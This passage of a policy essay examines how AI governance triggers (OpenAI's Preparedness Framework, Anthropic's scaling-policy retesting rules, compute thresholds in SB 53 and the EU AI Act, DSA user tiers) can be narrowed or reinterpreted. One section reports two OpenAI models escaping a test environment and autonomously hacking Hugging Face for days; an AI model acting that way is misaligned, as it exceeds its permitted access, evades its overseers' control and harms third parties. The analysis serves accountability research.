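None of this establishes that OpenAI silently reinterpreted its policy. No earlier model had reached High in cybersecurity, so there was no earlier practice to compare, and OpenAI published its reading on the day of the release. The practice was always allowed if OpenAI meant the narrower duty from the start, but it would be a breach if a court preferred the critics' reading. Internal plans from 2025 might settle what OpenAI meant, for example by showing whether staff expected to build these safeguards for any model that reached High. But a company can't rely only on what it privately meant by a public promise, and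 OpenAI announced its interpretation too late for anyone to object before the release.

### From Codex to Hugging Face

OpenAI said in February that it would make the condition more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. This document doesn't contain the disputed sentence. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

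Anthropic had also written a separate document for compliance with SB 53. In both cases, outsiders may find it harder to legally enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. A company may have good reason to separate the two, since a policy that goes beyond the law would become a liability if every sentence were enforceable. But anyone bringing a future complaint like the Midas Project's would have to address the phrase "in some cases" before arguing about any safeguard.

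By July, AI models were already acting autonomously. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The company paused access to the model after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The week the paper was published, OpenAI also disclosed that two models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

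The models had reportedly acted on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". His question is a good one because OpenAI already treated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so the company's own condition now seemed to be met. The hack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model, was equally autonomous in February.

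The hack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development". A model reaches that level by either finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

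Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at the Critical level, but acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough for the first test. That test also requires success against "many" systems, which a break-in at one company doesn't establish. The second test seems closer to what happened, though OpenAI could dispute whether the strategy was novel or the target well defended. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level and promised a technical report after its review.

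When the halt ends is also open to interpretation. Read literally, the framework requires development to stop until OpenAI has "specified" standards for safeguards, which it could do without putting any safeguards in place. Another part of the framework closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is still in development.

OpenAI's practice has since become stricter for at least one later model, Astra. OpenAI reports that it monitors all agentic uses of Astra for risky actions and misalignment, including during training and evaluation, and that an alert triggers a security response to review and interrupt the activity. This monitoring does not depend on anyone judging a deployment to be "large-scale".

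### The experimental label on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about what counts as a release. Google launched the model on March 25, 2025, described it as the company's most intelligent yet and labelled it "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got access first, and within days anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google didn't publish a model card, a short report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until April 16.

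Critics pointed to promises that Google had made to governments. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on all new "significant" public releases of models more powerful than the existing frontier. In Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to be publicly transparent about how it handled severe risks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments.

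Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, had told TechCrunch in early April that an experimental release was a limited way to get feedback before general availability, and that Google would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already tested the model for safety. Google later said it was keeping its commitments.

Under Google's interpretation, the card was early because the model didn't become generally available until June. Critics considered it three weeks late. The White House commitment set no deadline, so Google could also argue that a late report still met it.

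The label "experimental" can usefully warn customers that a model may change or disappear, but it doesn't limit how many people use the model. If a report is meant to tell the public about risks, the duty ought to start when the public gets access. Google's explanation would fit a test with a few hundred invited users better than an app open to everyone.

Google's history also counts against it. In February 2024 it published a technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro when only a limited group of testers had access to the model. A year later, with the White House commitment unchanged, it gave far more people access to a newer model without publishing a report, and explained its reading of the commitment after reporters asked. This looks more like silent reinterpretation than the Codex case does. But one early report can't show that Google thought it had to publish at that stage, so publishing that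 early may always have been optional.

### "Substantially assist" in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, regulates software that helps choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

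The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined that phrase in a rule. A tool counts in any of three situations:

- the employer relies solely on its output;
- the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses its output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

This is more precise than "substantially", but it leaves out a good deal of influence. Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score and an interview mark, each out of 100. Neither outweighs the other, so the tool appears to fall outside the rule. If interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, the interview can change a candidate's average by at most 5 points. If the software's scores run from 10 to 95, they can change the average by 42.5 points. The software then largely determines the ranking, even though the two scores have equal weight.

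The department published its definition, so the narrowing was open. It is harder to see how employers applied that definition. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. They found 18 posted audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates.

The study doesn't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because only some of the possible explanations for the missing audits involve a breach. Some employers may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the rule doesn't cover. An employer might have paid for an audit and kept it private on legal advice, because evidence of bias could lead to a discrimination suit. The students may also have missed some audits, since employers didn't always make them easy to find.

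The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which nobody outside the companies knows. The 18 audits would mean 60% compliance if 30 employers used them, but only 9% if 200 did. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because the law lets employers decide whether they are covered and doesn't make them report that decision. If the law had required employers with no covered tool in use to file a one-page statement saying so and giving reasons, the missing audits would have been much more informative.

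Official checks haven't settled the matter either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential cases because an outsider reading a website can't tell how much weight a manager gives a score. The department also relied mainly on complaints, and a rejected candidate who didn't know software had scored her would have no reason to complain.

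### Where a model ends and a system begins

Some trigger words, such as "AI model" and "AI system", look too basic to need a definition. Many AI rules, including the EU's AI Act, put different duties on the providers of each, so a company has to know which of the two it has built or changed.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 legal, technical and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between models and systems. They counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of models. Drafters often defined a model only by its relation to a system, or defined a special type, such as a "general-purpose" model, without first defining "model".

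Part of the trouble is that most of the definitions in laws and standards come from a few sources, especially a well-known AI textbook and a 2019 document from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Drafters who borrowed from them ended up with similar wording and the same ambiguities, which the OECD's later revisions made worse. The technology also changed. A "model" used to represent something outside itself, as a weather model represents the atmosphere, but it isn't obvious what a large language model represents. Other definitions treat a model as whatever the training process produces.

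These differences can affect who gets the blame. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because parts they had added had led the model to produce the material. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train it, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service couldn't remove it.

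They propose that, for today's neural networks, "model" should mean the trained parameters and the architecture that connects them. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the insurance company changes the system but not the model if it rewrites its software's instructions so that the software refuses more claims. Retraining the software on last year's refusals would change the model.

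Even with a clear boundary, companies could still choose the side with fewer duties. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had done further safety evaluations.

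A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, Google had released a new model under an old name. Otherwise, the parameters were the same, and only the system had changed under the proposed definition. In either case, the score had more than doubled, which should have triggered Google's promise, because that promise depends on performance and not on whether the model is new.

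## Numerical triggers

Google's promise to retest its models after a "material increase in performance" left Google to decide what was material. A numerical trigger replaces a word like "material" with a number. It needs a quantity, a way to measure it, a threshold and a duty that starts when the quantity crosses the threshold. The insurance company might promise to retest its software whenever its reviewers find errors in more than 1% of a random sample of 1,000 files. Here the quantity is the error rate, the company measures it by reviewing the sample, the threshold is 1% and the duty is retesting.

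Suppose a policy requires a manager to retest software when its error rate exceeds 1%. If she later wants to retest only above 2%, she has to change the written policy, and anyone who compares the two versions will see the change. But she could also tell reviewers to stop counting small mistakes as errors. The written threshold would still be 1%, and the software would cross it less often.

### 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations

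AI laws mostly base their numerical triggers on training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". Developers of these models have to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold only creates a presumption, so a developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such risks. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

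California's SB 53 went back to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* lists the duties of a developer whose model crosses the threshold: safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection. Some of these duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold.

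Compute is more practical than most other quantities because a developer can work it out before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its training data, and so knows in advance which duties it will have. Compute also tends to rise with capability, which is what lawmakers care about.

### How many models cross the thresholds

By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified 33 models above the EU threshold. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out. Far fewer had reached 10²⁶. The first in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the executive order that set that threshold. Epoch's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is also above 10²⁶, but it considers anything from half to twice its estimate plausible.

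Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures assume that the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. Under more cautious and more aggressive assumptions, the 2027 figure ranges from about 10 to about 80. The projections count only notable, publicly known models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model.

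Epoch has to estimate training compute because many developers don't publish it. It rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It based some of the others on models' test scores, working out how much compute such scores usually require. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it. A developer can count its own operations to determine whether a model crosses the threshold, but outsiders who want to check often have to rely on estimates.

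The group of models a threshold covers can change greatly even if nobody changes the threshold. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* found only two models from 2020 that were trained with more than 10²³ operations. Developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone, and by May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324. A law passed in 2020 with that threshold would therefore have grown to cover hundreds of models without being amended.

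A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, and whether that is a fault depends on the law's purpose. If lawmakers want to watch only the few most advanced models, the threshold soon covers too many. One alternative is a threshold that moves. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released. But under a law like that, a developer would have to know its rivals' compute to tell whether it was covered. If lawmakers are instead worried about a particular ability, such as helping amateurs make weapons, it makes sense for the law to cover more models as more of them gain that ability. A fixed threshold may then cover too few, because efficient models can gain the ability without crossing it.

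### Anthropic's retesting rule

Companies have used numerical triggers too, and Anthropic's is the easiest to follow over time. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required new tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and every three months. Effective compute is roughly how much compute a developer would have needed to train an equally good model before methods improved.

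The fourfold interval was meant to work with the policy's sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning at a sixth of that, or 100 units. In the worst case, a model shows no warning signs at 99 units and staff test it again at 396, well short of 600. With a tenfold interval, the next tests would have come at 990, after the model had become dangerous. The three-month rule covered improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which can make a model more capable without a new training run.

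| Version | What made Anthropic test or report again |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and similar methods |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A risk report every three to six months, plus a discussion of any public model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report |
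| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same reports, plus an analysis of any public model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has already publicly analysed |

The early history supports the claim that numbers prevent silent change. When Anthropic doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, it had to publish the new number, and a critic in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on the Effective Altruism Forum could immediately point out that the rule was weaker. The three-month rule had also let Anthropic see that it finished one set of tests three days late. If the policy had only required "regular" tests, nobody could have called them late. But Anthropic concluded in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it needed more flexibility, as well as better tracking of its own compliance.

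Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the fourfold rule in its February rewrite. The change matters more the faster AI improves. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it triples in six months, so a six-month deadline arrives before a fourfold increase does and the fourfold rule adds nothing. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, which is more than the old safety margin. The fourfold rule would have required new tests in less than four months.

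Anthropic removed the part of the trigger that would have mattered most if progress sped up. The company can still publish a report after three months instead of six, and a judgment that a new model is "significantly more capable" could bring an analysis sooner. But outsiders would have trouble telling if Anthropic started to require a bigger improvement before making that judgment.

Anthropic has also changed which models it compares new ones with. Version 2.0 compared each new model with the last one to undergo a full assessment, so small improvements added up towards the fourfold trigger. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, Anthropic has compared each new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, even if only in a system card. Four releases in a row could each be 1.5 times as capable as the one before, by some agreed measure. If each gets a short analysis in its system card,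 Anthropic might never find one "significantly" ahead of its predecessor, even though the last is about five times as capable as the model the series started from. NASA similarly judged each sign of O-ring damage against the one before. The regular risk reports limit the problem because they have to cover every publicly deployed model.

### What counts as fourfold

The policy kept the number four, but what it measured seems to have changed. Version 1.0 defined effective compute to include improvements from both fine-tuning and pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), only the pretrained model's performance counted towards the fourfold increase. Fine-tuning came under the six-month rule because the company had no good way to measure its effects. This may have been a clarification,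 since version 1.0 already tracked fine-tuning by the calendar. The changelog mentioned the new number of months but not the narrower definition.

The policy also left open some choices about how to measure effective compute. Anthropic planned to track it on a weighted mix of tasks, such as coding and science, but didn't state the weights. Suppose a new model improves as much in coding as it would from a fivefold increase in compute, but only as much in science as it would from a twofold increase. If the two subjects count equally, the average is 3.5, which is below the policy's fourfold threshold, so the company doesn't have to run the full tests. If coding counts for three quarters, the average is 4.25 and it does. Either weighting could be reasonable, and Anthropic could switch between them without changing the threshold. Anthropic called the measurement an "open research question" and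 said it might switch to a different metric.

A limit stated in months can also have this problem, because it needs a starting point. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant noted that the old policy seemed to require staff to finish each round of tests within three months of finishing the last. That is awkward if nobody knows how long the tests will take. The new policy seemed to set the date for starting them instead. If staff start at six months and the tests take another month, the results arrive after seven.

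California's threshold leaves room for similar choices. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to have an older model write some of the training data. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold only if writing the data counts. Orrick's account of the definition mentions training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not producing training data. A developer that left it out would still be applying the threshold, and outsiders might never learn that it had made a choice.

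These examples weaken the case for numbers but don't defeat it. A regulator can publish its counting method, which would make changes to the method as visible as changes to the threshold. Otherwise, a number can stay in a policy while the way it is applied changes, as happened when Anthropic's policy kept its sixfold margin while its staff relied on rough predictions.

### Matching Grok-3 from below the threshold

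A threshold can also lose its connection with risk even when everyone measures compute in the same way. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) uses, as an illustration, training methods that become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, training an equally capable model *t* years later would take 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations divided by 3 to the power *t*.

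| Date | Operations needed to match Grok-3 | Above California's 10²⁶? | Above the EU's 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| February 2026 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| February 2027 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| February 2028 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| February 2029 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

On these assumptions, a developer could first match Grok-3 without crossing California's threshold in about July 2026. If efficiency only doubles each year, that date moves to spring 2027. The rate affects when the threshold stops covering models as capable as Grok-3, but any steady improvement will eventually have that result.

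Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and a company can let a model make many attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 20 attempts, and software can check the answers, 100 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing a solution. The extra attempts make the system far more useful without adding to its training compute. Epoch didn't try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because the extra computing they use when answering may change the usual relationship between scores and training compute.

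Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a bigger one, a process called distillation, which gives the small model some of the bigger one's abilities with much less compute. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training misses the compute used to train the bigger model. Epoch thinks o3 is probably above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and its smaller version, o3-mini, is probably below it, though Epoch doesn't say whether OpenAI used distillation.

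Models below the thresholds can apparently come close to the leading models. Epoch AI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's R1 and other Chinese models had been closing the gap with American models released only months earlier. Neither R1 nor its base model is on Epoch's list of 33 models above the EU threshold. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

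A model as capable as Grok-3 may be less worrying in 2027 than Grok-3 was in 2025, since defenders will have had two years to prepare. This argument works better for cyberattacks, where defenders can fix flaws in their software, than for biological weapons, where defences may take many years to build. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower a model's safety level if defences improved, but not merely because other companies had released equally dangerous models.

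Everyone still reads 10²⁶ the same way, so none of this is silent reinterpretation. The same problem made the export controls on "high-performance computers" less effective over time. For the public, though, the effect can be similar to that of reinterpretation. A model that would have needed a safety framework in 2025 may not need one two years later, without anyone having decided to exempt it.

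### Triggers based on capability tests

A trigger can instead depend on what a model does in a test. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Each task would take a human expert about two to eight hours. Such a test can catch a model that is efficient, small or slow to answer, even if its developer used little compute to train it. But a developer can't find out whether the duty applies until it has built the model.

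The 50% figure was also less exact than it looked. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic complained that Anthropic had treated the threshold as a mere warning level, which it called a "yellow line". Another participant pointed out that the policy had listed five tasks only as placeholders and had said they would almost certainly change, and the critic accepted the correction. The threshold was therefore 50% of a set of tasks that Anthropic had yet to choose, and harder tasks would have made it more difficult to reach.

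The scoring method can matter as much as the tasks. In a later test report, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, on average, has a 65% chance of passing each task under this rule, so it would probably pass at least three of the five and cross the threshold. Averaging all the attempts would have given the same model a score of about 10%. Anthropic chose the more cautious method, but a company could switch to averaging without changing the 50% threshold.

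Version 2.0 replaced the score with descriptions of dangerous abilities, such as fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. An analyst at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, objected that this made it easier to shift the goalposts as models improved. That seems right, although the old threshold already left Anthropic free to choose the tasks. A firmer version would fix the tasks and the scoring in advance and have an outside body keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on them. The tests would still become obsolete, but they would be replaced on a known date, and people could ask about the change.

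### Results near the line

Any test can misjudge a model close to the threshold, and a small test is more likely to. Suppose a model can do 60% of all the tasks that Anthropic might have chosen. If staff pick five at random, the model has a 32% chance of passing two or fewer and appearing below the 50% threshold. With 100 tasks, the chance of scoring below 50% falls to about 2%. But tasks that take an expert several hours are expensive to design, so a company may not have 100 of them.

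Repeated testing can make this worse. If a company gives the same model three separate sets of five tasks, there is a 68% chance that at least one result will be below the threshold, so a company that relied on its lowest result could usually avoid the duty. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy partly guarded against this. If a test crossed the threshold and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could decide that the test had been too cautious and write a new one, but it had to update the published policy before it resumed training.

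Under version 2.0, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was "sufficiently below" it. If a model was barely below, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. OpenAI similarly rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out.

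This precaution is a sensible response to doubt when missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. But it brings back a vague standard, because somebody has to decide how far below the threshold is "sufficiently" below. Once models pass most of the quick tests, as Anthropic's did in biology, a company can rarely show that they are safely below the threshold. The precaution then applies to nearly every new model, and the test no longer helps distinguish between them.

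Precaution of this kind is also easier to adopt in a voluntary policy than in a law with penalties, since a company could fairly object to a fine for crossing a line that nobody can prove it crossed. Compute is better suited to such a law because a developer can count its operations and a regulator can inspect the records. A law could use compute to decide which developers have to run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards they need. Lawmakers could then set the compute threshold quite low, because a developer that crossed it with a harmless model would only have to pay for the tests.

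## Definitions that change with the size of a deployment

A numerical trigger starts a duty but usually doesn't change what the duty requires. President Biden's executive order required a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold to file the same kinds of report whether a thousand people used the model or a billion. A scale-dependent definition specifies how the duty grows with the number of users or decisions, the revenue or the potential harm.

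The simplest definition that changes with size uses tiers, with a short list of duties for small companies and a longer one for big companies. The tiers are still separated by a numerical threshold, which a company can stay below to avoid the longer list. A finer version ties the duty directly to a quantity, such as one reviewer for every 60 files, so there is no threshold to stay below.

### Forty-five million users

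The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) describes the Act's tiers of duties. Every such service has some basic duties, hosting services have more, and online platforms and marketplaces have still more. The heaviest duties fall on "very large" platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and reduce risks, including those to elections, public health and children, and submit to independent audits.

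The threshold of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, the Commission must reset the threshold to a tenth of the population if the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. That would take a change of roughly 22 million people. By October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, so the threshold has stayed the same. The Commission ends a service's designation only after the service has been below the threshold for a full year.

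The Commission can designate a platform quickly. Shein, a fashion retailer, opened its European site to other sellers in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users the following February. The Commission designated it two months later.

Designating ChatGPT took longer. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission didn't designate it until August 31, 2026, when OpenAI was reporting 159.1 million. The legal question was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is an "online search engine", so the user count was of little use until someone had interpreted that term. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates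 ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that the designation covers information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, because the Act covers risks from a service's "related systems". If the Commission gradually came to treat more of ChatGPT as related, OpenAI's duties would grow without any change to the threshold or the Act's text.

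The top tier also isn't divided further by number of users. A service with 46 million users and one with 400 million must both reduce their risks, and the user count doesn't determine how much reduction is enough.

### Revenue in SB 53

California's SB 53 has two tiers for developers of frontier models. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The table follows the text of the Act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

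| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summarise risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No duty to send risk summaries | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
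| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |

Revenue is easy to check and gives some idea of who can afford a safety team, but it is a poor measure of danger. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that the Act counts a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one frontier model would count as large, while an AI laboratory with $400 million would not, even if its model were far more dangerous. The previous-year rule also adds a delay, so a laboratory that earned $50 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

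The legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but neither tier measures those risks directly.

### A draft definition of appropriate review

The insurance company could tie its definition more closely to harm. Under this draft, review of a decision is "appropriate" only if a trained person examines the file before the decision takes effect and the company meets all three limits for that level of harm. The numbers are illustrative, and a real drafter would need trials to choose them.

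| Harm if the decision is wrong | Minimum time per file | Maximum files per reviewer per day | Share of planted errors reviewers must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a small sum the claimant can recover later | 1 minute | 240 | 70% |
| Serious: a large debt or a delay in treatment | 5 minutes | 60 | 80% |
| Severe: death or lasting injury | 20 minutes | 15 | 95% |

At the minimum pace, a full caseload takes four or five hours of an eight-hour day. The rest is for difficult files, phone calls and breaks.

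Assume that 80% of decisions carry low harm, 18% serious and 2% severe. The caseload limits then determine how many reviewers the company needs.

| Harm | Reviewers for 1,000 decisions a day | Reviewers for 100,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 ÷ 240 = 3.3 | 80,000 ÷ 240 = 333.3 |
| Serious | 180 ÷ 60 = 3.0 | 18,000 ÷ 60 = 300.0 |
| Severe | 20 ÷ 15 = 1.3 | 2,000 ÷ 15 = 133.3 |
| Total, rounded up | 8 | 767 |

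The original ten reviewers are enough until the company makes about 1,300 decisions a day. After that, it has to hire more reviewers, make fewer decisions or amend the policy. Unlike the heap puzzle, the policy has a threshold that everyone can see, although it is arbitrary.

At $40 an hour, 767 reviewers cost about $61 million a year, or roughly $2.45 per decision. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong at every level of harm and reviewers catch exactly the required shares, about 139 wrong decisions a day get through. In the earlier example, ten reviewers with very good screening software let 140 through, so the other 757 reviewers would barely reduce the number.

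They would change who suffers from the errors. If the software and its reviewers miss errors equally often at every level, one severe error would get through every two days, compared with nearly three a day under the screening software. A cheaper policy would have 134 people read every severe file and let software choose which of the others the original ten should read. That seems better if the software is that good, as long as the company amends its promise to review every decision.

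The catch rate needs a separate pass mark, because a test on 100 planted errors is imprecise. Reviewers who really catch 95% of severe errors would score below 95 about 38% of the time. With a pass mark of 90, they would pass about 99% of the time, while reviewers who catch only 80% would pass less than 1% of the time.

Above 10,000 decisions a day, another clause could require an outside auditor, instead of the company, to plant the errors. At that volume, the auditor's fee would be small per decision, and a weak test would leave more people at risk.

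### A hundred slides a day

None of the AI laws or guidance described so far limits the workload of reviewers, but American law has for decades limited how many Pap smears one person may check. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers in the smears. Under the federal rules that followed, one person may examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, and must take at least eight hours to examine that many. That works out to 288 seconds a slide, which happens to be the time the insurance company's reviewers had for each decision at 1,000 decisions a day.

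Besides the limit, the rules require laboratories to re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that staff judged normal, and each screener to take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. The combination is close to the draft definition, which suggests that such a definition is workable, at least where someone can later establish the right answer and the cases look alike, though insurance claims vary more than slides do.

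Some automated devices pick out the parts of a slide that most need attention. In 2010 federal regulators told laboratories to count a slide as half if a person looked only at those parts. Someone who examined slides only this way could then examine 200 a day under the same limit of 100. The regulators changed the interpretation openly, by publishing the counting method. An insurance company that privately decided to count each AI-summarised file as half would be making the same change silently.

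### Splitting, idle minutes and small systems

Companies can divide a deployment to stay in a lower tier. This wouldn't help much with the draft's caseload limits, because the required staff rises in proportion to decisions. Two companies making 50,000 decisions a day would each need 384 reviewers, one more in total than a single company making 100,000. The clause about outside auditors is easier to avoid, since a company could split 100,000 daily decisions among eleven subsidiaries, each making about 9,100.

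SB 53 adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. The DSA counts users service by service, so a company with two separate apps of 40 million users each could stay below the DSA's threshold with both. Companies can also dispute what belongs to a service. Zalando, which sells its own products alongside those of other sellers, challenged its designation as a very large platform, but the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025.

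Sorting files by harm gives a company another way to weaken the requirement. If the insurance company reclassified every serious file as low-harm, it would need 542 reviewers instead of 767 and save $18 million a year. The company could then reinterpret "serious" as it could previously reinterpret "appropriate". A drafter could reduce this risk by listing types of claim under each harm level and having the auditor check a sample of the classifications.

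A reviewer can meet a minimum time by opening a file and ignoring it for five minutes. The planted errors are there to catch this, but they work only if reviewers can't recognise them, and only for the kinds of error the tester thought to plant. The average can also be high even if a few people aren't paying attention. If five of the 133 severe-case reviewers caught nothing and the rest caught 98%, the group would still catch 94%, so the auditor would have to test people individually as well.

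The opposite complaint is that good reviewers don't need the minimum time. If a team catches 95% of planted errors in ten minutes a file, a twenty-minute minimum wastes half its time. The company could reasonably ask for a lower minimum if it published the test results and the new minimum together.

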